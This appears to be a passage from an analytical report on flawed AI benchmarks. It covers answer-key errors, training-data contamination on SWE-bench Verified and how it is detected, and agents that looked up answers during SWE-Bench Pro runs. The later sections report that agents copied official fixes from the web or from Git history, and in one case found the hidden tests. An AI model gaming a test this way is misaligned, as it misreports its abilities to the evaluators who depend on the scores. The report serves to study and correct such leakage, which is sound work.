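| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 (13%) |
| All twelve models succeeded | 60 | 0 |

Finding no errors in 60 questions suggests that the error rate is low, but the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. The auditor and reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the tested models, so the audit's developers have released the flagged questions for doctors to check.

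*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* uses the whole pattern of answers instead of unanimity. If a benchmark measures one underlying ability, each question's results should fall within a predictable range. For example, stronger models should usually do better on a question than weaker ones. Experts can check the questions where stronger models do worse.

### The right file with the wrong contents

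As with shared scoring code, even complete lineage records would not have revealed these errors, because everyone used the official files and every hash matched. A record could have caught a different error in Epoch AI's 2025 article. Epoch AI meant to run GPT-5 32 times with high reasoning effort, but a bug in its software ran the model with medium effort instead. Comparing the recorded setting with the plan would have exposed this after the first run. The same comparison can't catch a wrong mathematical answer in the key, because the plan would contain the same key.

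Records could expose some wrong keys if they also showed where each answer came from. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the paper that introduced MMLU-Redux, found questions for which the original source gives B as the answer and MMLU gives C. It adds that poor documentation of how the dataset was compiled makes errors hard to trace. If each question linked to its source, a script could compare the two and find such copying mistakes. This would help less with FrontierMath, whose problems are original, but a record of who checked each answer would at least show which ones had been checked only once.

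### Which corrections need a new run

Once somebody has found an error, lineage records show which scores it affects. Whether stored answers are enough to correct those scores depends on what the benchmark's maintainers changed:

| Change to the benchmark | What an old run needs |
|---|---|
| Corrected answer in the key | Re-scoring of the stored answers |
| Repaired checking script | Re-scoring of the stored answers |
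| Removed question | Recalculation without that question |
| New tests for a coding task | Running the tests on the stored code |
| Reworded question or task | A new reply from the model |

If a question is reworded, the model has to answer it again because its old reply answers a different question. If a FrontierMath problem left out a necessary condition, a model may have assumed a different one and solved that version correctly. Changing the answer key would not show how the model would have answered the full problem. Models also need to be rerun if the maintainers rewrite SWE-Bench Pro's underspecified and misleading prompts, but not if they only relax the tests.

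If a model is no longer available, the laboratory can compare it with others on the questions worded the same in both versions. In FrontierMath, 203 of the original 350 problems had no reported errors, and the comparison could also include any problem where only the answer key changed. Most of the problems are private, so outsiders would need Epoch AI to do the calculation.

Re-scoring also has to treat all models alike. In *The Shared Word* (2026), which tests models on Dutch word puzzles, the researchers first checked a few models' wrong answers by hand and found some that fitted the clues as well as the official answer. Accepting only those would have favoured the models they had checked. There were 18,866 different wrong answers, too many to read, so they reviewed every remaining answer that had occurred at least six times, added the valid ones to the key, and re-scored all the experiments.

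The stored answers must be the ones the models actually gave. Degtiarev and colleagues found that an earlier version of their own software had filled in some models' answers from the key, which made the models appear to agree with it when they had not. Fixing the fault multiplied the number of unanimous conflicts by eleven.

### Comparing scores across versions

A benchmark score can change after correction because answers are regraded or questions are removed. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists reviewed the questions, answer keys and grading of six benchmarks. After they repaired some flawed questions and excluded others, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The second figure covers only the questions they kept.

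Excluding questions can raise a score considerably even if no grades change. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right. Experts then exclude 20 questions it got wrong and correct the answer keys for 10 others, which gives it 10 more points. Its score rises from 50% to 75% (60 of 80). With the old answer key, it would have scored 62.5% (50 of 80) on the remaining questions, so half of the increase comes from the exclusions. Publishing the 62.5% score too would let readers separate the two effects, and a laboratory with stored grades can calculate it in seconds.

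Dataset versions prevent the more basic mistake of comparing scores from different sets of questions as if they were from the same test. FrontierMath had this problem before version 2. In April 2025, Epoch AI measured about 10% for OpenAI's o3, far below the December 2024 figure. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* noted that both the model and the number of problems had changed between the two results.

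Epoch AI now keeps version 1 on a separate page and had already given the older problem sets dated names, such as "frontiermath-2025-02-28-private". These names help only if they stay attached to the scores. A chart that labels both versions "FrontierMath" could show the best result on Tiers 1–3 rising from 29% in October 2025 to 87% in June 2026. If every error in version 1 made correct answers fail, the formula above suggests that Fable 5 would have scored only about 50% on it, so much of the apparent gain would come from the corrected problems. If the dataset version were stored with each score, charting software could leave the two points unconnected. Epoch AI could then measure the real change by running the newer model on the old problems or the older model on the new ones.

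## SWE-bench Verified: solutions in the training data

Repairing a benchmark's questions and tests doesn't help if a model has already seen the solutions. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, in August 2024, and developers widely quoted scores on it when releasing models. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. Its two reasons were that many of the tests were faulty and that models had already seen the solutions.

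The two problems are connected, because a model that remembers the original developers' code can pass even a faulty test.

### Faulty tasks that models solved anyway

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models were to blame for the remaining failures. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required one particular implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention, and a further 5.1% had various other faults. One test for Pylint, a program that checks Python code, imports a function called "get_annotation", which the description doesn't name.

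OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16.4% of the 500, well above the earlier estimate of 5–10% in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI considers these tasks extremely difficult or impossible as written. A model that failed all of them and passed everything else would score 83.6%.

Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). That is about 469 tasks, and only 418 have no known fault, so the model must have passed more than 50 of the 82 faulty ones. The engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly. Otherwise, the model may have guessed what the tests required or memorized the solutions, as with the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

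OpenAI had seen signs that its own GPT-5.2 relied on memory when it solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a new parameter in the web framework Django, "edit_only", that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. This shows that the model had information from after the bug report, but it doesn't prove that the model was trained on the benchmark itself, because a programmer who knew the later versions would have had the same advantage.

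### How OpenAI probed for remembered solutions

OpenAI then tested whether models could recite the solutions. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the ID, the description, the tests and the *gold patch* (the original developers' fix). GPT-5 had 15 turns to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview to reveal details of the task. It could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the other model's reply, and it adapted its approach as it went. After each turn, a judging model rated how much new information about the task the turn had revealed. When the evidence looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

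All three models reproduced gold patches or details of the descriptions for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash Preview received only a task's number and returned the fix to Django's username check, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. GPT-5.2 received a fragment about a missing username and reproduced a change that also covered a missing password, which the fragment did not mention.

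Nobody can deduce line numbers and comments from a bug report, so these examples are strong evidence that the fixes were in the training data. The fixes could have come from the projects' GitHub pages rather than a copy of the benchmark, but the effect on the score would be similar.

The probing doesn't show how much contamination raised the scores. OpenAI published selected examples but no contamination rate. A model that recites a fix after several turns of prompting may not recall it during an ordinary test, or might have solved the task without recalling it. The username fix, for example, replaces the symbol for the end of a line with a stricter one in two places, and a competent programmer could work that out from the description. A model that fails to recite a fix may also still have learned something useful from it.

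In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common such memories are. Human experts revealed each description piece by piece, starting with the broadest facts, and checked whether the model supplied details it had not yet received. For every model tested, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear evidence of leakage. In more than 18%, the model recalled part of the actual patch or its tests. The 18% figure is stronger evidence, because the 65% includes weaker forms of recall such as naming an affected file, which a model could do from general knowledge of the project.

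### Finding the right files without seeing the code

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, asked two older Claude models to name the files that needed changing. In the hardest version, the models saw only the bug report, without any code or file names. For comparison, the team used BeetleBox and SWE-rebench, two other collections of bugs from popular open-source projects. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

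| Source of the bugs | Named every right file | Named at least one |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 73% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 43% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% | 35% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 34% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise the first column, where the model does about four to five times as well on SWE-bench Verified. Part of that gap is probably due to the number of files each bug involves. In BeetleBox, the model often found one right file but not all of them, which suggests that many of those fixes involve several files. The second column is a fairer comparison, and there the model does about twice as well on SWE-bench Verified.

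The advantage also depends on the setup. When the models were also given a list of the project's files, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found at least one correct file for 87% of the January 2025 bugs and 84% of those in SWE-bench Verified.

Still, a twofold difference is hard to dismiss when the model has no file names to choose from. It could arise without any memory of the fixes, either because the model remembers the projects' layout or because of information in the bug reports. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier manual check of SWE-bench in which 33% of successful patches involved a solution already in the report or its comments.

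### Why outsiders can't check directly

The evidence so far is indirect because of a gap in the available records:

1. Training contamination is an overlap between a test set and a training corpus, the collection of data from which the model learned.
2. To show the overlap directly, somebody has to compare the two, and needs a record of both.
3. An outside evaluator usually has only the test set, because most leading developers don't publish their training data.
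4. The evaluator's lineage record can't fill the gap. It can identify the tasks, the harness and the model's release, but only the developer knows what went into the model.

A complete lineage record of an evaluation would therefore look the same for a contaminated model as for a clean one. Evaluators can work around the missing record of training data in several ways, each of which gives partial evidence about contamination.

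#### Release dates and training cut-offs

Dates can rule out memorisation of recent material. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place in March, after Anthropic's stated cut-off for Claude Mythos Preview's training data. If that cut-off is right, the model's score of 97.6% can't come from memorised solutions.

Dates are much less useful for older material. Prathifkumar and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 94% of SWE-bench's issues predate the training cut-offs of the most common models. Contamination is therefore possible for nearly every task, but the dates don't establish that it happened for any. Some developers also don't publish a cut-off, so Wu, He and colleagues (2026) had to assume in *BenchChecker* that it fell three months before the model's release. New tasks eventually have the same problem, because later models may be trained on them.

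#### Canary strings

A *canary string* is a unique series of characters that a benchmark's creators put in every file so that developers can find and remove those files before training. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* traces the practice to BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022. If a model can reproduce a canary string, its training data almost certainly included a document containing that string.

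A canary string works only if developers filter for it and everyone who copies the questions keeps it attached. It can't protect SWE-bench's solutions, because the original projects published them without one before the benchmark existed.

#### Statistical membership tests

A *membership test* is an attempt to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. These tests are usually based on the idea that a model assigns higher probabilities to the words of a text it was trained on. *Cross-Context Verification* points out that such tests need access to these probabilities, which most models available only through a company's servers don't provide.

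Contamination tests can fail even with access. Wu and colleagues tried four of them on three open models whose training data they knew. They measured accuracy as the probability that a test ranks a contaminated item above a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For individual patches in SWE-bench Verified, all four tests scored close to 0.5. A patch is often only a few lines long, which is probably too little text for a reliable signal.

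Their own method, BenchChecker, needs only the model's written replies. It first tests whether the model has seen the project as a whole. It selects pieces of code that recur within the project but are rare elsewhere, gives the model the beginning of each, and counts how often the model supplies the exact continuation. If a model that had never seen the project would succeed at a rate of P₀, the probability of at least k successes in n attempts is

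p = Σ C(n, i) P₀^i (1 − P₀)^(n − i), summed from i = k to n.

If P₀ is 8% and the tester makes 50 attempts, about 4 successes are expected, and 10 or more would happen by chance only about 0.6% of the time. By this test, every closed model that Wu and colleagues examined had seen the projects behind SWE-bench Verified.

The second stage checks whether the fix was still in the project's code just before the model's cut-off. This check identified contaminated patches with an accuracy of 0.94, but it examines only the project's public history. BenchChecker is therefore essentially a careful version of the argument from dates, and it can't tell whether a particular model developer left the fix out of its training data.

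### What developers report about their own data

Developers can search their own training data for benchmark material. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports removing documents with five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, documents in which more than 40% of the 20-token sequences matched a benchmark, and any document with a known canary string.

Some test material got through. On one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Opus 4.5 reached the fraction 27,903/32,768 and had to add its numerator and denominator. The sum is 60,671, but the model wrote 237, which was the official answer. Anthropic then found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the training data. The stored reply provided a clue to the contamination, and Anthropic could confirm it because it had access to the training data.

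Anthropic did similar checks for Claude Mythos Preview and found most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv Reasoning, a test about scientific charts, in the training data. To see whether this affected the score, Anthropic rewrote 100 items to change the correct answer while keeping the difficulty about the same. The model scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals, which suggests that memorization contributed little. Anthropic also found many images from another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, but could not write comparable new questions, so it left that score out of its report.

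For SWE-bench, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each tested model's patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability that the tested model had memorised the gold patch, based on signs such as identical comments. Excluding every task rated above 0.7 for any model removed 8–15% of each SWE-bench version and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points.

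Anthropic concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement. This is reasonable for Mythos Preview's lead over older models, but it is little help in judging whether the scores themselves are too high. If two models remember the same solutions, both scores are too high and the difference between them may hardly change. Anthropic also notes that the results are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some harder tasks that the older models could not solve.

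Such disclosures are valuable, and some are unflattering to the developer, but outsiders can't repeat the searches and often can't recalculate the scores. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* points out that when Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, it said some tasks showed signs of memorisation but didn't list them or give a score that excluded them. METR likewise had to rely partly on Anthropic's word when it compared public and private tasks. Publishing the list of flagged tasks would be a simple improvement, because anyone with the results for each task could then recalculate the score.

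### Searching public training data

A few developers publish their training data, which lets outsiders look for the overlap themselves. Reading through trillions of words for every test question would take far too long, so researchers build an index first.

The search engine infini-gram uses a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the sentence "the cat sat on the mat", the positions where "the cat" and "the mat" start are next to each other in the list. A program can therefore find every occurrence of a phrase much as a person finds a word in a dictionary, by repeatedly narrowing the range. However, the index is about six times as large as the text.

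In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the index to 44% of the text's size with a method that geneticists use to search DNA. Their index stores only one in 32 entries of the suffix array, plus a compressed rearrangement of the text from which a program can reconstruct the missing entries. They indexed 46 terabytes in about 50 days on a single machine. Counting the occurrences of a short phrase takes less than half a second.

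To measure contamination, the team cut each test question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and looked for exact copies:

η = number of pieces found in the corpus / total number of pieces.

A question counts as contaminated if η is at least 80%. If a question has 40 pieces and 34 of them appear somewhere in the corpus, η is 85%. For large benchmarks, the team used a sample of 1,000 questions. These are some of the results for two well-known training corpora and a month of web pages:

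| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Web crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| GPQA (science) | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |

For SQuAD, the figures refer to the passages, not the questions. A language model then sorted the contaminated items from all 24 benchmarks in the study. In DCLM-baseline, 83% of these items appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's format, and 11% appeared without an answer.

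Xu and colleagues got the SWE-bench figure of 0.2%, or one task in 500, by searching web pages for the text of the problems. The solutions are in code, so this figure does not necessarily contradict the findings above, and searches of code give much higher figures. According to Prathifkumar and colleagues, an earlier study found that 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified overlapped with the training data of StarCoder, an open programming model, after experts had checked the matches. Wu and colleagues examined six bug-fixing benchmarks, including this one, and found that more than 85% of the source projects were in The Stack v2, a public collection of code, and that more than half of the fixes were still in the projects' later versions. A contamination rate means little unless the record also states what the researchers searched for, where they searched and what counted as a match.

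OLMoTrace, which Xu and colleagues cite, searches in the other direction, tracing a model's outputs back to its training text. With an open model, an evaluator could use such a tool to look for the source of a suspicious patch.

### Removing test items before training

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its Olmo models and decon, a tool for cleaning it. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), decon samples short word sequences from a document at regular intervals and checks them against the benchmarks. When one matches, decon examines the words on either side and removes the document if enough of them also match.

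The first version missed SQuAD v2 because of a data preparation error. It also handled DROP badly, because DROP's questions are short and refer to a long passage. The developers corrected this by checking questions, answers and passages separately. A record would therefore have to include the tool's version and settings, as with Math-Verify.

*Olmo 3* describes this cleaning only for the later stages of general training, when models seem to memorise the most. The tool found, for example, that Flan, a popular collection of instruction examples, contains complete validation sets with template text inserted between the questions and answers.

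*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a newer family of open models, describes a scan of all the training data with an adapted version of decon. The highest contamination rate in any part of the data was 0.026% of documents. Because this is a share of documents, not of test questions, even a rate this low can cover a whole benchmark. In a collection of 10 million documents, 0.026% is 2,600 documents, enough to include every task in SWE-bench Verified five times.

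### What exact matching misses

The scan for *K2-Horizon* looked for runs of eight matching words, and its developers acknowledge that it can't find paraphrases or translations. For example, one document might contain this invented question: "A shop sells pens at 3 for $2. How much do 12 pens cost?" Another might ask what a dozen pens would set you back at three for two dollars. The two questions don't share three words in a row, but a model that learns the answer to one, $8, has the answer to the other. Synthetic training data makes such paraphrases more common, because developers often ask a model to generate new exercises from existing ones.

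In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such *semantic duplicates* in the training data of Olmo 3. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, found the training items closest to each test item, and had a language model judge whether the closest matches were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from Codeforces, a programming contest site. No single filter that developers of well-known models have described removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

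The definition is broad enough to count a function for flattening a nested list as a duplicate, though this is a common exercise that would appear in almost any collection of code. Many people would call that ordinary learning. But the team also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in a dataset for a later stage of Olmo 3's training. The developers have since corrected this, which was possible because outsiders could search the data.

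Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how duplicates affect scores. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both, although none of the duplicates were derived from the second half. When duplicates made up four in 10,000 training items, roughly the rate the team estimated for real training data, accuracy on the second half rose by 10–11 points. The team had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's original training data, so the experiment shows how much duplicates at that rate could raise a score, but not that they raised Olmo 3's own score.

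If this result holds more widely, removing the contaminated questions and recalculating the score won't be enough. The remaining questions may also be too easy for the model, because it has trained on very similar ones.

### The same score with different amounts of memorisation

Suppose a model has memorised 20% of a benchmark and answers those questions correctly 95% of the time. It answers the rest correctly 50% of the time. Its score is

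0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 50% = 19% + 40% = 59%.

If the model would have got 50% of the memorised questions right without having seen them, its score should have been 50%, and memorisation added 9 points. But many other combinations also give 59%:

| Share memorised | Success on those questions | Success on the rest | Score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 59% | 59% | 0 |
| 10% | 95% | 55% | 59% | 4 |
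| 20% | 95% | 50% | 59% | 9 |
| 40% | 95% | 35% | 59% | 24 |

The total score can't distinguish these cases. Even the share memorised and both success rates aren't enough. If a model has memorised a share m of the questions, answers them correctly at a rate r, and would have answered them at a rate b without having seen them, then

inflation = m × (r − b).

In the example, m is 0.20 and r is 95%. The inflation is 3 points if the memorised questions are easy and b is 80%, but 15 points if they are hard and b is 20%. No record of the evaluation contains b, because b describes a model that doesn't exist.

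One way to estimate the inflation is to look only at tasks the model probably hasn't seen. Wu and colleagues used BenchChecker to remove probable contamination from SWE-bench Verified, which left 174 tasks for most of the leading agents. Success rates fell by 5–12% of their original values. However, the remaining tasks were harder on average. Tasks that take a person one to four hours made up 8% of the full benchmark and 14% of what was left. The team's published counts make it possible to work out how much each agent's score would have fallen from this alone, if its success rate at each level of difficulty had stayed the same:

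| Agent | All 500 tasks | Expected on the harder mix | Actual on the 174 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 76.3% | 74.7% |
| OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.4% | 67.3% | 62.1% |

The harder mix of tasks accounts for more than half of the first agent's drop. The second agent still loses about five points, though chance can shift a score by several points with so few tasks. The remaining tasks may also differ in other ways, because BenchChecker treats a task as clean when later versions of the project no longer contain its fix.

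Chen and colleagues kept the tasks but reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what the program did. Django's "QuerySet", for example, might become "LedgerSuite". GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Renaming had the largest effect of any single change.

The disguise might lower scores by making the tasks harder. To test this, the team applied it to 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model scored 17.27% with and without it. This result supports the memory explanation, but the same proportional drop would have been only about four points, or four or five tasks. The test also can't distinguish memory of a solution from familiarity with a project's names, which human developers rely on too.

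The most direct method is to train the model twice, with and without the test items. The developers of Olmo 3 did this for one late stage of training. Contamination had inflated the results on DROP, SQuAD and the mathematics test Minerva. Some of the gain on DROP may have come from useful practice, though, because the cleaning also removed over 60,000 DROP training examples. GSM8K had leaked completely, but the model trained on the cleaned data did better on it. *Olmo 3* cites an explanation from the developers of Marin, another open model, that the leaked questions were in a different format from those in the test.

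## SWE-Bench Pro: agents that looked up the answer during the test

A model that never saw a solution in training can still find it during the test if the environment contains a copy or allows web access. Coding benchmarks are especially exposed to this run-time leakage because many of their tasks are old bugs with published fixes.

In 2025, users of SWE-bench discovered such a leak. The test environment contained the project as it stood before the fix, along with its Git history, the record of its past versions. SWE-bench's maintainers thought they had removed everything after the starting date, but later versions were still there, including the official fix, and some agents found it. The maintainers called this a bug and released corrected environments. One maintainer estimated that it affected a tiny fraction of runs, but nobody had yet searched the stored trajectories systematically.

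As Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) note in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the same leak later turned up in SWE-Bench Pro.

### Cursor's audit of 731 runs

Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own AI models, measured how often an agent used leaked fixes. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an auditing agent that read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor received the task and the full trajectory, but not the result, and decided whether the model had retrieved the known fix or worked it out. It judged that 63% of the successful solutions were retrieved.

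In 57% of the trajectories, the model found the accepted fix or the corrected file online and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project history, because Cursor was still using environments from before the correction. One agent came across a copy of the benchmark that included the hidden tests and the official solution.

An agent can also infer from its environment that a solution exists. One task involved a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and began looking for the solution.

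Cursor then ran the tests again in a stricter harness, which hid the project history until grading and blocked the web except for approved sites that supply software packages. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Jain gives more results for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages:

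| Model and effort setting | Standard harness | Strict harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.13 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.33 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.55 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.40 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.27 |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points in the standard harness but by only 6 in the strict one, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two models disappears. Composer 2.5 drops from third place in this table to last.

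Cursor has an interest in these results because it competes with the companies whose models it tested, and it promotes CursorBench, a benchmark built from non-public code, as a better alternative. But it probably wasn't trying to flatter itself, since it reported that its own model had the largest gap on SWE-Bench Pro, and Jain writes that Cursor doesn't consider the standard score reliable for Composer.

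A bigger weakness is that Jain reports no error rate for the auditor and no comparison with human reviewers. The drop in scores is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the auditor's judgement. But closing the web also prevents legitimate uses, such as reading documentation, which limits this evidence. Agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

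### Many of the retrieved fixes weren't necessary

Although 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's passes used retrieved solutions, its score fell only 14 points in the strict harness, evidently because it could solve most of those tasks without looking up the answers. It originally passed about 637 of 731 tasks, roughly 401 of them with retrieved solutions. In the strict harness it passed about 534, or 103 fewer.

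This makes it difficult to correct the score from the stored trajectories:

| Treatment of the 401 retrieved solutions | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 87.1% |
| Count them as wrong | 32% |
| Run the model again without access | 73.0% |

A laboratory that had only the trajectories could say that the score without access was between 32% and 87%, apart from chance variation. To narrow that range, it would have to run the model again, as with the web leak in the chemistry example.

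Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI found a similar pattern while repairing SWE-Bench Pro. A leading model had copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, or about two-thirds. The 114 tasks it no longer solved make up 15.6% of the 731 tasks, close to Cursor's 14.1 points.

Some results change between two runs by chance, and a separate repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified by Zheng and others, offers a rough estimate of how many. Dan and colleagues report that blocking the leaks in that project turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Chance should produce about as many changes in each direction, so if all 15 improvements were luck, about 15 of the 186 losses probably were too. That leaves around 170 losses that chance doesn't explain.

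### What a hash of the environment can identify

Developers usually distribute these environments as container images, which are files with content hashes. As with the wrong answer keys, matching hashes did not reveal the fault. Once someone finds it, a query for the faulty images' hashes can list every affected run.

The benchmark's name alone isn't enough to tell whether agents could look up the answers during a test. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that publishes a dashboard of model scores, made a corrected copy of SWE-Bench Pro that replaces the project history with a single starting version until grading and blocks five GitHub addresses. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that the official images in the same testing framework may remain unpatched. Two laboratories could therefore both use that framework and report a "SWE-Bench Pro" score, even if only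 one had fixed the leak. Epoch AI avoids this ambiguity in its own tests on SWE-bench Verified by keeping a dated list of changes with version numbers. It also removes later project history and blocks network access.

CAIS also compared its scores with those that the developers had published. These are the figures for two of OpenAI's models:

| Model | CAIS, simple scaffold | CAIS, OpenAI's Codex scaffold | Developer's figure |
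|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (xhigh) | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |

The gaps are not a reliable measure of leakage. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-5.4-mini's score by 12 points with the leaks closed in both cases. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher in the corrected environment (56.7%) than in Anthropic's own test (53.4%), and the two results for Opus 4.5 were almost the same. To isolate the effect of the leak, an evaluator has to keep everything else constant, as Cursor tried to do.

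Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, checked specifically whether agents used stored history. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 passed by reading the answer in more than 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs that Datacurve reviewed. Cursor's results for Opus 4.6 suggest that such access made almost no difference to its score. Both findings could be right if the model could have solved those tasks without reading the answer, though the two companies may also have used different prompts and settings.

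DeepSWE's first version had a related weakness. If a project's developers had since added code similar to a DeepSWE task, an agent might have found it in the project's history. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) describes a search of the original projects that found no such code as of 5 June, so this leak could not have affected the earlier scores, and no agent had to be rerun to rule it out. The new version deletes later history anyway. Ten model configurations were tested on both versions, and their scores changed by between −3.8 and +9.1 points for reasons other than this leak. The new version also changed the grading and repaired some tasks.

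An image hash has a more serious limitation in Cursor's case because it doesn't record whether the agent could reach the web. The hash can identify runs in which the project history was exposed, but Opus 4.8 Max used the history in only 9% of its trajectories and the web in 57%. A run with a fully corrected image and an open connection would have the correct hash and could still contain many retrieved fixes. The lineage record therefore also has to state the network setting, including which addresses the agent could reach.

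Even with both pieces of information, the record shows only that an agent could have retrieved the answer. Determining whether it did requires the trajectory, because a finished patch identical to the official one might come from the web, from training data or, for a simple bug, from the model's own work.

### Web-browsing tests with published answers

Some tests can't be run without web access. BrowseComp asks agents to find obscure facts online, so evaluators can only block pages that give the answers away and look for any pages they missed.

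Anthropic had to do this twice for Claude Opus 4.6. After publishing the model's scores, it improved its detection software and found more questions that the model had solved in an unintended way. It found three in the best single-agent run and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. It found eleven in a multi-agent run, blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. The model got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

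Each question is worth about 0.08 points, so the effect is tiny in both cases, but the two methods can give different scores. If Anthropic had marked all eleven questions as wrong, the second score would have been about 85.9%. If it had repeated the three single-agent questions, the model might have answered some of them correctly. A footnote stating which method produced a corrected score would be useful.

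Leaks can be far more common in older tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied agents that search the web on six medical benchmarks. They distinguish between search results that point to a benchmark or a likely source of its questions, pages that contain the question or its source text, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. Their main experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose every search and page visit they could inspect. Their counts give these rates for the most serious kind of leak:

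| Benchmark | Questions | Questions where the agent found the answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 | 24% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 | 8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 | 3% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 | 3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 3 | 2% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 | 1% |

The agent answered about 95% of the 507 exposed MedMCQA questions correctly. Leaving them out would lower its overall score from 87.3% to about 85%.

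Wang and colleagues report that leaks raised scores by up to 4% on the subset of Humanity's Last Exam. This figure matches the gap between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its 20.8% on questions where no suspicious address appeared in the search results. But the two scores cover different sets of questions, and the agent found a complete answer for only three of the 149. Even if it would otherwise have missed all three, finding those answers raised its score by only 2 points.

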